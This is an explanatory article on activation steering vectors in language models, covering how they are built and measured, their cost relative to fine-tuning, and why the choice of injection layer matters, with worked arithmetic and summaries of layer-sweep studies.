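# Steering vectors as a quick test of language model behaviour, and the choice of layer for injecting them

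## What a steering vector is and how it serves as a quick test

A steering vector is a list of numbers that a researcher adds to a language model's internal state while the model generates text, to make some behaviour stronger or weaker. This doesn't change the model's weights, the billions of numbers set by training, so the original behaviour returns when the researcher stops adding the vector. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares steering with two more familiar ways to change what a model does. Fine-tuning (further training) changes the weights, prompting changes the input, and steering changes the internal values that the model computes from them.

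A steering vector takes minutes to build, so researchers can use one to try out a change in a model's behaviour before training for it. Suppose a developer wants a model that flatters its users less. Training costs money and is awkward to undo, so the developer can first steer the existing model away from flattery and use the result to decide whether the training is worth the cost.

### Layers, tokens and the residual stream

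A language model works on tokens, which are pieces of text about the size of a short word. It turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers, and Llama-3.3-70B has 80. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step then processes each token separately. The layer adds its results to the incoming vector and passes the sum to the next layer.

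Each token therefore has a running vector that every layer takes its input from and adds to. Researchers call this vector the residual stream and its value at a given layer the activation at that layer. In GPT-2-XL, a 2019 model used in much of the early work, the activation for one token is a list of 1,600 numbers. After the last layer, the model converts the running vector into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. A higher logit means a more probable token.

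Because each layer adds its output to the activation, a researcher can add a vector too, and every later layer then computes on the altered sum. A recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), defines a steering vector as a direction in activation space that, when scaled and added to an intermediate activation, shifts the output towards a targeted behaviour. The layer where the vector is added is the injection layer, and the signed number that scales it is the steering coefficient. Steering assumes that a behaviour corresponds at least roughly to a direction in the space of those 1,600 numbers. Ostermann and colleagues point out that the correspondence need not be exact for steering to work.

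### How to build one

The first vectors to be called steering vectors were found by optimisation. In *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) adjusted a random vector by gradient descent until GPT-2, with its weights frozen, produced a target sentence. The result depended on where the vector was added. When it was added at every step inside layer 6 or 7 of 12, the model reproduced the sentences perfectly, scoring 100 on BLEU-4, a measure of word overlap. The score was 34 when the vector was added to the input embeddings and under 7 when it was added just before the output. The drawback was that every sentence needed its own optimisation run.

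Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, dropped the optimisation. Their recipe needs one contrast pair, for instance the prompts "Love" and "Hate". Run the model on each, record the activations at layer $\ell$, and subtract:

$$v_\ell = h_\ell(p_+) - h_\ell(p_-)$$

Here $p_+$ is the prompt that shows the property, $p_-$ is its opposite, and $h_\ell$ is the activation at layer $\ell$. To steer, run the model on a new prompt and replace the activation $h_\ell$ with

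$$h_\ell' = h_\ell + c\,v_\ell$$

where $c$ is the steering coefficient. When the two prompts run to several tokens, the subtraction gives one vector per token position, and Turner and colleagues added these to the first positions of the new prompt. The opposite prompt does real work here. When they used "Love" with a blank prompt as its opposite, GPT-2-XL still completed "I hate you because" with insults; with "Hate" as the opposite, the completion turned affectionate.

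A single pair also carries accidents of wording, and averaging over many pairs washes some of them out. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, computed

$$v_\ell = \frac{(a_1 - b_1) + (a_2 - b_2) + \dots + (a_N - b_N)}{N}$$

over $N$ contrast pairs, which gives the mean-difference vector. Here $a_i$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ for the text in pair $i$ that shows the behaviour, and $b_i$ is the activation for the other text. Each of their pairs was one multiple-choice question written out twice, ending once in the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and once in the other letter. One question asked the model whether it consents to a change that would make it use more slang. The two texts differ in a single token, and the activations come from that token. The number of pairs ran from 290 for corrigibility (willingness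 to accept correction) to 1,000 for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. During generation they added the vector at every token after the user's prompt.

The direction can also come from a probe, a simple classifier trained to separate honest from dishonest activations. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) use this method in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* and report that the probe's direction lies close to the mean-difference direction at all layers. *Implementing activation steering*, a walk-through for beginners, implements steering in a couple of dozen lines of code. Steering requires access to the model's activations, which companies that offer a model only through an online interface generally do not give.

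### A worked example

Suppose each activation had two numbers instead of thousands, and three contrast pairs gave the differences (2, 1), (1, −1) and (3, 0). Averaging these gives the mean-difference vector (2, 0). The second number varied in sign across the pairs and averaged to zero.

Steering with a coefficient of 1.5 adds the vector (3, 0), so an activation of (4, 3) becomes (7, 3). The original activation has length 5, since 4² + 3² = 5², and the added vector has length 3. If 5 is a typical length for that layer, the relative dose is 3/5, meaning the added vector is 60 per cent as long as a typical activation.

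The relative dose is worth tracking because the coefficient alone gives little indication of how strong the intervention is. Turner and colleagues measured the dose for a vector made from "Anger" minus "Calm" in GPT-2-XL. With the coefficient held at 1, it shrank from the early layers to the late ones. The vector worked well at layer 20 with a coefficient of 10, where the addition was nearly ten times as long as the residual stream, much larger than they had expected. However, they added the vector only at the first few tokens, so this figure is not a guide for methods that add one at every token of the answer. Panickssery and colleagues found that large coefficients degraded the text. They also acknowledge that they used the same coefficient for every layer when searching for the best one, which may have favoured some layers over others.

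### Measuring the effect

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measure a steering vector's effect as a single number, called steerability. They score each multiple-choice question by the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour minus the logit of the other answer. They repeat this at seven coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5, average the scores at each coefficient, and fit a straight line to the averages. Steerability is the slope of that line.

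Three points are enough to show the arithmetic. Let the mean score be −1 at coefficient −1, 0.5 at coefficient 0, and 1.4 at coefficient 1. Because the coefficients average to zero, the least-squares slope is the sum of coefficient times score, divided by the sum of the squared coefficients:

$$\frac{(-1)(-1) + (0)(0.5) + (1)(1.4)}{1 + 0 + 1} = \frac{2.4}{2} = 1.2$$

The score rises by about 1.2 for each unit of coefficient, which is the slope. A slope near zero would mean the vector has little effect, and a negative slope would mean it has the opposite of the intended effect.

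The slope doesn't show that the effect was already flattening in the example, where the first step raised the score by 1.5 and the second by only 0.9. The slope also depends on the vector's length. While the response stays roughly linear, doubling the length doubles the steerability without improving the direction. This matters when comparing layers, because their vectors differ in length.

Averages also hide individual failures. A mean slope of 1.2 could come from ten questions with a slope of 1.2 each, or from eight with a slope of 2 and two with a slope of −2. The thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) therefore also reports the share of "anti-steerable" inputs, which are those that steering pushes the wrong way.

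### The test as a procedure

Put together, the quick test runs as follows.

1. Write contrast pairs for the behaviour, and set aside separate questions for choosing settings and for the final check.
2. Run the model on the pairs and store the activations at every layer. One pass over the data gives a candidate vector for each layer.
3. Try combinations of layer and coefficient on the validation questions, and keep the best.
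4. Steer with that one setting on prompts that played no part in the earlier steps.
5. Train the behaviour into the model, revise the pairs and try again, or drop the idea.

"Best" in step 3 needs a definition, because the strongest steering often ruins the prose. Herbster and colleagues choose the setting that shows the most of the desired trait while keeping the text at least 90 per cent as coherent as it was without steering under a well-behaved system prompt. Some minimum like this seems necessary, because otherwise a search can settle on a setting that makes the model express the trait in gibberish.

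Keeping steps 3 and 4 separate is good practice, but early studies did not always do so. Panickssery and colleagues compared layers on the same 50 held-out questions per behaviour that they used to report the effect size, which tends to overstate the effect at the chosen layer. Tan and colleagues split each dataset 40-10-50 into questions for extraction, for choosing the layer, and for the final measurement.

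As for step 5, a developer's project notes titled *steering vectors bridge* describe the vector as the prototype and training as the production version, with a trial on held-out conversations in between. The notes show the intention but give no evidence that the trial predicts anything. *VSPO* (2026) links steering and training more closely by training on steered answers. It builds a vector from 200 pairs, picks the strongest layer, generates answers at coefficients between −0.3 and 0.3, and then uses reinforcement learning to reward the better ones.

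### What the test costs

Panickssery and colleagues report the figures most favourable to steering. On Llama 2 7B, building a vector took under five minutes on one graphics processor (GPU), while fine-tuning on 1,000 examples of the same kind took ten minutes on two, or 20 GPU-minutes. Extraction has stayed quick on larger models. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) reports about 15 minutes of preparation for a related method, with 1,000 contrast pairs on a compressed 70-billion-parameter model.

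Neither 2023 figure includes the search for a layer. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers, and the sweep tried two coefficients at each layer on 50 questions, for a total of 3,200 short runs per behaviour. Extracting the vector from 1,000 pairs takes 2,000 runs. If all the runs go at the same speed, the sweep adds about eight minutes and brings the total to 13 GPU-minutes, which is still below 20. The layer search therefore uses up most, but not all, of the time saved on multiple-choice questions, where the researcher only has to compare the logits of two letters.

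Testing a steering vector on free text takes longer, because the model has to write whole answers and a second model has to grade them. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (Robertson, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) treats the choice of layer and coefficient as a search limited to 50 trials. Each trial takes four to five minutes to generate 100 answers and another half a minute to grade them, so all 50 take roughly four hours for one behaviour. On average, the search came within 5 per cent of its best result after 13.7 trials, or about an hour. Narrowing the layers first, using a score computed from the activations, reduced this to 8.2 trials. But a tester can only tell that the search had come this close after running the remaining trials and finding nothing much better.

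In other projects, too, testing vectors took longer than making them. For each model in *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), extracting 1,536 vectors took three to four hours on one H100 GPU, while evaluating about 98,000 steering configurations took 10 to 18. *IDEEA* (2026) reports that the sweeps behind its results took about 1,200 GPU-hours, nearly all of it for evaluation, and that a method that changes the model's weights would need the same evaluation.

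Each additional steering setting requires only an evaluation, while each additional fine-tuning setting also requires a training run, but the number of settings matters too. Someone who would have run a single fine-tuning job with default options and graded it once may well use more compute on a steering search than on the training. Steering needs less compute when training is long, when fine-tuning needs its own search over learning rates and amounts of data, or when there are a dozen candidate behaviours and most of them will prove to be bad ideas.

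A tester could also save work by finding a good layer once and reusing it. Tan and colleagues fixed layer 13 for Llama 2 7B and layer 21 for Qwen 1.5 14B after finding that the best layer barely changed between behaviours. But Robertson and colleagues, working with 20 different concepts and free text, found that the best layer changed a great deal.

Whether the test is worth the hours it takes depends on how well the steered model shows what a trained model would do, and on how much the result varies with the layer. A fixed vector pushes in the same direction whatever the conversation is about, whereas fine-tuning can alter every layer and can teach a model to behave differently in different contexts. The steered and trained models might agree on average but differ in exactly the cases a developer cares about. If a vector does nothing at layer 10, the behaviour may be hard to change, the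 pairs may be poor, or the vector might have worked at layer 14.

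## Theory of why the layer matters and how steering relates to changing weights

What a steering vector does to the output depends on how the later layers respond to it. Write $f(h)$ for everything the next layer adds to an activation $h$, so that the layer passes on $h + f(h)$. If a researcher first adds $c\,v$ to the activation, the amount passed on changes by

$$c\,v + \big[f(h + c\,v) - f(h)\big]$$

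The first term is the vector, which the residual stream carries forward unchanged. The bracketed term is the change the vector causes in what the layer adds to the stream. The next layer receives both and adds a change of its own, and this repeats at each layer until the model converts the total into logits.

The bracketed term can reinforce the vector or cancel it. If each layer added a tenth of the vector it received, the vector would be 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, times as long after ten layers. If each layer instead subtracted a fifth, 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent, of the original length would remain. Real layers also change the vector's direction, in ways that depend on the text.

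Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, followed vectors through two real models. They trained the vectors with reinforcement learning instead of building them from contrast pairs. With the model frozen, they placed a single vector at one layer and adjusted it until the model solved more maths problems, then repeated this for each remaining layer. They tracked each vector's effect with cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles.

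In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose 28 layers are numbered 0 to 27, the change caused by the injected vector was nearly the same for every token one layer after the injection. In later layers the changes for different tokens became less alike, with similarities to their average falling to about 0.3, before becoming more alike again near the end. The change from the layer-14 vector also grew less similar to the vectors trained for later layers, with a similarity of 0.53 to the vector trained at layer 15, 0.23 to the one at layer 17 and 0.1 to the one at layer 21. So a good vector at one layer doesn't simply become the good vector of a later layer, and a tester needs a separate vector for each layer.

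Yet the average change at the final layer pointed in roughly the same direction whichever of layers 0 to 26 the vectors steered, with similarities of at least 0.75. *Steering Awareness* (2025) reports that, between layers 28 and 41, the changes caused by vectors for 18 different concepts all turned steadily towards a shared direction associated with detecting steering. Part of a vector's effect in the late layers may therefore be a general reaction to steering, whatever the concept.

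### Adding the vector too early

An early layer may not represent the concept yet. In the multiple-choice pairs of Panickssery and colleagues, the two texts differ only in the final answer letter. Before the first attention step, the activation at that letter encodes the letter but nothing about the question. The difference between the two activations is therefore either "A minus B" or "B minus A", and if each letter matches the behaviour in half the pairs, the average over many pairs is close to zero. The difference can reflect the behaviour only after attention has brought in information from the question.

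Even when a concept is detectable, it may not be in a form that affects the output. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) examines this difference in Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers. A small neural network could detect sequence concepts from layer 1, but they aligned with the model's own conversion to logits only from layer 19. For geography, the two layers were 7 and 22. Steering sequence concepts at the layer where a trained probe was most accurate raised the target's probability by only 0.004. Word transformations and analogies had no gap between the two layers.

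Later layers can also undo the change. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering towards happiness at a single layer changed the probe readings at that layer, but the effect disappeared from the readings a few layers later and the model's behaviour did not change. Steering a range of layers produced an effect that lasted to the output. The paper attributes the disappearance to self-repair, a tendency of later layers to compensate for a disturbance. That is plausible, but the residual stream still carries the original vector forward, so later layers may have cancelled it, or the probes at those layers may read from a different direction. The drift that Sinii and colleagues measured makes the second explanation hard to rule out.

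*Subliminal Clocks* (2026) finds a similar fading in diffusion language models, which produce text by refining a whole passage over many steps. A vector injected at layer 6 shifted the model's internal estimate of how far the refinement had progressed, but the probe readings were almost back to normal by the final blocks, except when the vector pushed the estimate towards extreme values. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports clearer signs of resistance in Llama-3.3-70B with steering at layer 33 of 80, and hypothesises that an earlier injection leaves more computation to correct the disturbance. The researchers chose layer 33 after seeing how it performed.

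Early injection can still work with the right vector. On the six maths benchmarks used by Sinii and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 14.3 per cent without steering, 35.1 with a trained vector at layer 0, 40.1 with one at layer 16, the best single layer, and 43.8 after full fine-tuning. The layer 0 vector thus achieved about 70 per cent of the improvement from fine-tuning. Part of the gain comes from making the output less random, since the unsteered model scores 24.8 when it always picks the most probable token. Training can search for an early direction that later layers will turn into something useful, whereas a mean-difference vector can only use what the model has already computed at that layer. If a sweep finds nothing at layer 2, the extracted vector failed there, but another vector might have worked.

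Theory is also weakest at early layers. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) predicts how each next token's probability changes as the steering coefficient grows. Its predictions hold qualitatively across several models, but at early layers the tokens that come to dominate under strong steering are less often related to the concept.

### Adding the vector too late

When the vector is added after the last layer, no later layer processes it. Ignoring a final rescaling, it changes the logit of a token with output weights $u_t$ by $c\,(u_t \cdot v)$ in every context. It therefore favours the same tokens everywhere, but the effect is noticeable only where those tokens were already plausible.

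Sinii and colleagues found that their last-layer vector in Qwen2.5-Math-7B raised accuracy from 14.3 to 29.4 per cent, mostly by making the model more likely to begin its answer with "To". Appending "To" to the prompt without the vector raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of the vector's gain. In Llama-3.1-8B, the favoured opening was "Step", and accuracy rose much less, from 11.7 to 14.7 per cent.

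A vector added at the penultimate layer works differently from one added at the last layer because it passes through one more layer of processing. With the vector at the penultimate layer, Qwen reached 36.9 per cent. Adding the same vector inside the final layer, after the attention step, preserved over half the gain, while adding it after the whole layer reduced the effect to about that of a last-layer vector. The vector worked through the feed-forward step, also called the multilayer perceptron or MLP, and through its direct effect on the logits, without changing which earlier tokens the model attended to. A new vector trained for the point just after attention did equally well, at 38.8 per cent. Besides "To", the steered model favoured words about process, such as "calculations" where it would have written "solution", and line breaks of the kind that often precede a block of maths.

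Injecting the vector at a late layer can make a quick test misleadingly successful, because the vector could raise the logit of the answer letter on multiple-choice questions without changing the model's written answers.

The best layer should then be one where the concept has formed and enough layers remain to act on it. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) turns this into a formula, multiplying the information already encoded at a layer by the room left for later layers to act on it, and tests it on models that handle text, images and sound. For Qwen2.5-Omni, the formula gives layer 20, which is where steering worked best. This match is weak evidence because the researchers tuned the formula's two parameters separately for each model. For MiniCPM, even the tuned formula gave layer 10, while steering worked best at layer 19.

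A layer can also be a poor place to inject a vector for reasons unrelated to its depth. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained vectors at layers 23 and 24 reached only about 21 per cent, while those at the layers on either side reached 35.5 and 38.2 per cent. Sinii and colleagues traced the drop to the rescaling at the start of layer 25. A vector trained for the point just after that rescaling recovered nearly all of the lost performance. No general account of early and late layers would have predicted this drop, which is a reason to measure the layers near a favoured one too.

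### Why equal coefficients are unequal doses

Comparing layers is harder because the residual stream gets longer with depth. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) derives this from the way layers add to the stream:

$$\|h + f(h)\|^2 = \|h\|^2 + 2\,h \cdot f(h) + \|f(h)\|^2$$

If the layer's contribution is at right angles to the stream, the middle term is zero and the length still grows. If such a contribution is 30 per cent of the stream's length, each layer multiplies the length by $\sqrt{1 + 0.3^2}$, or about 1.044, and 32 layers multiply it by roughly four. The stream grows faster if the contribution points along it, and shrinks only if the contribution points sufficiently against it. *Feed-Forward Steering in Transformer Residual Dynamics* (2026) also measures growth with depth. The growth can be abrupt. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports a length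 of about 75 at layer 22 of a two-billion-parameter model and about 188 at layer 24.

In the earlier worked example, the vector of length 3 was a relative dose of 0.6 because the stream had length 5. At a later layer where the stream has length 50, the same vector is a relative dose of 3/50, or 0.06. A researcher would have to multiply the coefficient by ten to restore the original dose there.

The relative dose matters because the model rescales the activation to a standard length before each attention and feed-forward step, so these steps respond mainly to the activation's direction. If the added vector is at right angles to the activation, a dose of 0.6 turns the activation by 31 degrees and a dose of 0.06 by about 3.4. A layer sweep with one coefficient would compare a strong dose at one layer with a weak dose at another, and a tester could easily mistake the difference in dose for a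 difference between the layers.

Mean-difference vectors offset some of this because they are differences between activations, so they tend to lengthen as the stream does. The offset can be incomplete, since Turner and colleagues measured a shrinking dose in GPT-2-XL.

A better solution is to set the dose directly. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) scales the vector to a chosen fraction of the length of each token's activation, instead of using a constant coefficient. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026), a study of a speech model, scales the vector by the median length of the stream at each layer, which gives tokens with unusually long activations a smaller dose. Its code then multiplies the dose by $1 - \ell/31$ at layer $\ell$. A nominal strength of 0.30 is therefore 0.30 at layer 0 but about 0.15 at layer 15, so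 readers comparing results need to know the dose after every scaling step.

The same care applies when comparing two vectors at one layer. *Genesis Steering* (2026) measures how much steering it takes to flip a model between refusing and complying. In Tülu-3-8B, the raw vectors ranged in length from about 2.8 to 5.9. The coefficient needed to flip the median prompt varied widely, but varied little once the vectors had the same length. Without that correction, the longer vectors would have seemed more efficient.

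Pushes of the same relative size can still have different effects at different layers. In *Look Before You Steer*, steering at layer 24, close to the output, failed completely and made the text incoherent. The paper attributes this to the residual stream's greater length there, which made each push about 2.5 times as strong. But its coefficients are multiples of the stream's length, so the push was no larger relative to the stream than at layer 22. Part of the explanation may be that few layers remained to absorb the push.

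### The same change made in the weights

Adding one fixed vector at every token is the same as giving a layer a bias, a constant that the layer adds whatever its input, so a developer could store the vector permanently in the model's parameters. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) describes how to store another form of steering, which removes a direction from the stream. If $d$ is a direction of length 1 and a layer writes $W_{\text{out}}z$ to the stream, replacing $W_{\text{out}}$ with $W_{\text{out}} - d\,d^\top W_{\text{out}}$ removes exactly the part of the layer's output along $d$. A related edit amplifies that part. Adding a vector can introduce a feature that is absent from the activation, but neither of these edits can.

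The quick test depends on whether steering can imitate the changes that training makes to the weights. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) analyses this for small weight changes in the kind of MLP used in Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. The MLP multiplies its input $h$ by two matrices to get $a_g = W_g h$ and $a_u = W_u h$. It applies a nonlinear function $\phi$ to $a_g$, multiplies the result by $a_u$ element by element (written $\odot$) to get $m = \phi(a_g) \odot a_u$, and multiplies $m$ by a third matrix to get the output $W_d m$.

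If a small $\Delta h$ shifts the input, the output changes by approximately

$$W_d\big[\phi'(a_g) \odot a_u \odot (W_g\,\Delta h) + \phi(a_g) \odot (W_u\,\Delta h)\big]$$

If training instead changes the three matrices slightly, the output changes by approximately

$$(\Delta W_d)\,m + W_d\big[\phi'(a_g) \odot a_u \odot (\Delta W_g\,h) + \phi(a_g) \odot (\Delta W_u\,h)\big]$$

The brackets have the same form, except that steering has $W_g\,\Delta h$ where training has $\Delta W_g\,h$. Training also has an extra term, $(\Delta W_d)\,m$, because it changes the last matrix. Shifting the MLP's input cannot in general reproduce this term, but shifting its output can, so Adila and colleagues argue for steering after the MLP. Both formulas leave out errors that grow with the square of the change, so doubling the change roughly quadruples the error. Turner and colleagues used steering vectors nearly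 ten times as long as the residual stream vector, which is far outside the range where the approximation is safe.

They then argue for steering after the whole layer, or block, once the model has added the MLP's output back to the stream. In a small Llama model, the MLP's output was only 40 to 70 per cent as large as the block's output. The rest of the block's output comes from attention and from what the stream already held, so an adapter (a small trained add-on) must sit after the block to respond to all of it. This part of the argument doesn't apply to a fixed steering vector, because adding a constant to the MLP's output gives the same sum as adding it to the stream a moment later.

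Their adapter compresses the activation into a few numbers, usually eight, expands these back to full size and adds the result to the stream. With one adapter at every layer, they trained a number of parameters equal to about 0.04 per cent of the model's total. Across four models and six benchmarks of reasoning and maths, average accuracy came within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning. On the two smallest models, the adapters beat LoRA, a common method that trains low-rank changes to the weights. LoRA used about eleven times as many parameters as the adapters. On Qwen 3 4B, LoRA did better, averaging 0.8 points above full fine-tuning, while the adapters averaged 0.9 below. Adila and colleagues acknowledge that they changed both the location and the number of layers, so the results don't isolate the benefit of steering after the block.

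### Changes that only one method can make

Adila and colleagues also prove that, despite the approximation, steering and fine-tuning are not interchangeable, because each can express functions the other cannot. A block outputs $x + F(x)$, where $x$ is the incoming stream and $F(x)$ is the MLP's contribution. Retraining the MLP's last matrix changes only $F(x)$, whereas a linear adapter after the block acts on the sum and can't treat $x$ and $F(x)$ separately.

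Their example has two dimensions, with $x$ and $F(x)$ both on the first axis, so the base model outputs $(x + F(x),\ 0)$. The available functions are:

- fine-tuning: $(x + \alpha_1 F(x),\ \alpha_2 F(x))$
- steering with an adapter: $(\beta_1 (x + F(x)),\ \beta_2 (x + F(x)))$

Let $F(x)$ be $x$ when $x$ is positive and zero otherwise. Inputs of −2 and 2 then give (−2, 0) and (4, 0). Suppose a developer wants (−2, 0) and (4, 2), which copies $F(x)$ into the second position. Fine-tuning does this with $\alpha_1 = \alpha_2 = 1$. The adapter can't, because its second number must be zero when the sum is −2, which requires $\beta_2 = 0$, and then it can't be 2 when the sum is 4. If the developer instead wants both outputs doubled, to (−4, 0) and (8, 0), the adapter does this with $\beta_1 = 2$, but fine-tuning can't change the −2 because $F(x)$ is zero for that input.

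A fixed vector can do neither, since it moves both outputs by the same amount. The example is deliberately simplified. A real model has thousands of dimensions, and training can also alter earlier layers and the inside of $F$. In practice the two methods often overlap. When Adila and colleagues trained weight changes and adapters together without constraints, the two learned nearly the same directions early in training.

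### From trained weights to a fixed vector

This does not justify treating a quick test as a forecast of training. Adila and colleagues trained their adapters on each task and let the shift depend on the input, whereas a quick test uses a fixed average taken from the untrained model. The theory does not imply that this average equals the shift that training would produce.

Steering and a weight change that have the same effect on one input can have different effects on another. For example, if an MLP computes $3 \times \max(0, 2h)$, its output is 6 when $h = 1$. Adding 0.1 to $h$ raises the output to 6.6, and so does raising the inner weight from 2 to 2.2. When $h = 2$, the original output is 12, but the same steering raises it to 12.6 and the same weight change raises it to 13.2.

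Adila and colleagues also trained a version with one fixed vector per layer, which is closer to a steering vector. Its average accuracy was 1.7 to 4.7 points below full fine-tuning, depending on the model. On ListOps, a test of processing long nested lists, Qwen 3 4B lost 11.8 points with fixed vectors and 3.1 with the input-dependent adapters. On Llama-3.1-8B, however, fixed vectors slightly outperformed fine-tuning on two of the six benchmarks. A fixed shift can evidently be enough for some tasks, at least when the shift is learned through training.

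Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, start from the weights and work back to a vector. They first train a LoRA weight change $\Delta W$ for a behaviour and then consider a model with weights $W + s\,\Delta W$, where $s$ runs from 0 (the original model) to 1 (the trained one). For an input $x$, the activation at a given layer is

$$h'(x, s) = h(x) + s\,\frac{\partial h'}{\partial s}(x, 0) + r(s)$$

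The derivative gives the direction in which the activation starts to move as the weight change is phased in. This direction differs from input to input, so it is averaged over many prompts to get one steering vector.

This introduces two errors, and they bound both. The remainder $r(s)$ comes from treating a curved path as straight:

$$\|r(s)\| \le \tfrac{1}{2}\,s^2 \sum_i \sup_{0 \le s^* \le s}\left|\frac{\partial^2 h'_i}{\partial s^2}(x, s^*)\right|$$

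Here $i$ runs over the entries of the activation, and the supremum is the largest curvature between 0 and $s$. The averaging error, measured as the mean squared distance between the derivatives for individual prompts and their average, is at most $L^2Q^2/2$, where $L$ is the greatest distance between any two inputs in the sample and $Q$ is an upper bound on how fast the derivative changes with the input. Weaker steering makes the first error small compared with the intended effect. It doesn't do the same for the averaging error, which shrinks in proportion to the effect.

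To test the method, they trained three small models to write with elaborate analogies, in bullet points or in archaic language, and used classifiers to check how often the requested styles appeared, alone and in combination. At a single layer, their best vectors produced the styles 46.4 per cent of the time on average, against 27.4 for mean-difference vectors. The weight changes themselves did considerably better. They covered every layer, so the fairest comparison is with vectors derived from them and added at every layer:

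| Model | Weight changes | Vectors at all layers | Vector at one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 92.4% | 81.2% | 64.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 78.9% | 35.4% | 42.5% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 68.5% | 34.3% | 32.0% |

Converting the weight changes to fixed vectors kept most of the trained behaviour in Qwen but lost about half of it in the other two models. The loss also varied by behaviour. In Mistral, switching from the weight changes to the all-layer vectors cut the rate of analogies from 76 per cent to 0.3 per cent, but the rate of bullet points only from 93.8 to 64.7 per cent. These vectors had the advantage of being derived from the trained weights, which a vector built before training cannot use.

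## Layer sweeps that steer at every layer in turn

Researchers can't tell from theory which layer is best in a given model, so they run layer sweeps, steering at each layer in turn and comparing the effects. The first sweeps showed clear peaks. Later sweeps covered more models and more ways of measuring behaviour, and the peak appeared at different layers, partly because of how researchers ran the sweeps.

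### The early sweeps

Turner and colleagues swept the layers of GPT-2-XL using one vector, made from the word "weddings" minus a blank, and one prompt, "I went up to my friend and said". They held the coefficient at 1, generated 200 completions of 40 tokens at each layer, and counted words such as "bride", "marry" and "honeymoon". The vector worked even at the first layer, and its effect rose until layer 6 of 48 and then declined. At layer 6, more than 90 per cent of completions mentioned weddings, compared with about 2 per cent without steering.

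Layer 6 is an eighth of the way through the model, yet the same paper says steering works best at the middle layers. Both could be true if the best layer depends on the vector. A topic taken from a single word may need less processing than a contrast such as praising against hurting. However, one of the paper's showcase examples also steers towards praise at layer 6. Its other examples use layers 15 to 24. Most of the searches behind them covered only layers 6 to 24, so they could not have found a peak in the second half of the model.

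Panickssery and colleagues steered at each layer in turn in two Llama 2 Chat models, testing seven behaviours with coefficients of −1 and 1 and 50 held-out multiple-choice questions per behaviour. The effect was largest at and around layer 13 of 32 in the 7B model, and usually peaked at layer 14 or 15 of 40 in the 13B model. Similar peaks across seven behaviours are better evidence than a result from one wedding vector. However, all seven tests used the same A-or-B format and the same coefficients, so a distortion from either would have moved all the peaks together.

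The peaks are consistent with the activations. When Panickssery and colleagues plotted activations at the answer letter, the points from early layers separated only by letter. About a third of the way through the model, the points also began to separate by whether the answer showed the behaviour. For refusal in the 7B model, this second separation appeared suddenly between layers 9 and 10, a few layers before the best layer for steering.

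They also added the layer 13 vector at other layers, so that only the injection layer varied. The vector still worked, and at some earlier layers it worked better than at layer 13, but its effect fell steeply around layer 17. They suggest that the model may have already used the relevant information by then. The residual stream grows gradually across layers, so a vector of constant length is a smaller relative dose in later ones. That could explain part of the pattern, but gradual growth would not easily produce such a steep drop.

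Turner and colleagues tried the opposite, taking a vector from an early layer and adding it at a later one. They took the difference between "Anger" and "Calm" before any layer had processed the words and added it at layer 20, which made the completions little or no angrier. The difference taken just before layer 2 had a larger effect, but it was erratic and weaker than that of the usual layer 20 vector. They conclude that a substantial part of the vector's effect comes from processing in the first two layers. But activations also have a much smaller norm before the first layer than before layer 2, so the earliest vector was smaller as well as less processed.

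### Sweeps over more models

Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They studied two methods, related to steering vectors, that are meant to replace the worked examples in a prompt. If a prompt lists several countries with their capitals, a model will usually continue the pattern. A function vector is meant to produce the same result without the examples. It is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads (the parallel units inside an attention step), and it is added to the residual stream. A task vector is an activation copied from a prompt with examples, and it replaces the activation at the injection layer.

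They tried both at every layer on 11 word tasks, including antonyms, past tenses, capitals and translation, and compared the accuracy with the model's accuracy after seeing five examples. The table gives the share of model and task combinations that, at the best layer, reached each fraction of the five-example accuracy.

| Method | At least half | At least 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 20% |
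| Function vectors, wider search | 76% | 52% |
| Task vectors | 69% | 35% |

The best layer varied widely between models and tasks, and some models did not respond at any layer. Task vectors often did well at their best layer but poorly on average across layers, so a tester who fixed the layer in advance would often have missed the effect. All seven of the larger models tested with task vectors responded reasonably well, but Da Silva and colleagues found no pattern in the models' architectures that explained the failures.

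Function vectors would probably score lower than these figures if the setting were chosen beforehand, because Da Silva and colleagues reported the best score on the same 50 word pairs that they used for the search. The wider search covered eight numbers of heads and eight strengths, so a full grid on a 32-layer model would contain 2,048 settings for each task.

The study weakens the common assumption that a range of layers that works well in two or three models will also work in the rest. It does not show that the best layer for sycophancy or refusal is equally unpredictable, because neither method uses mean-difference vectors and the tasks have right answers.

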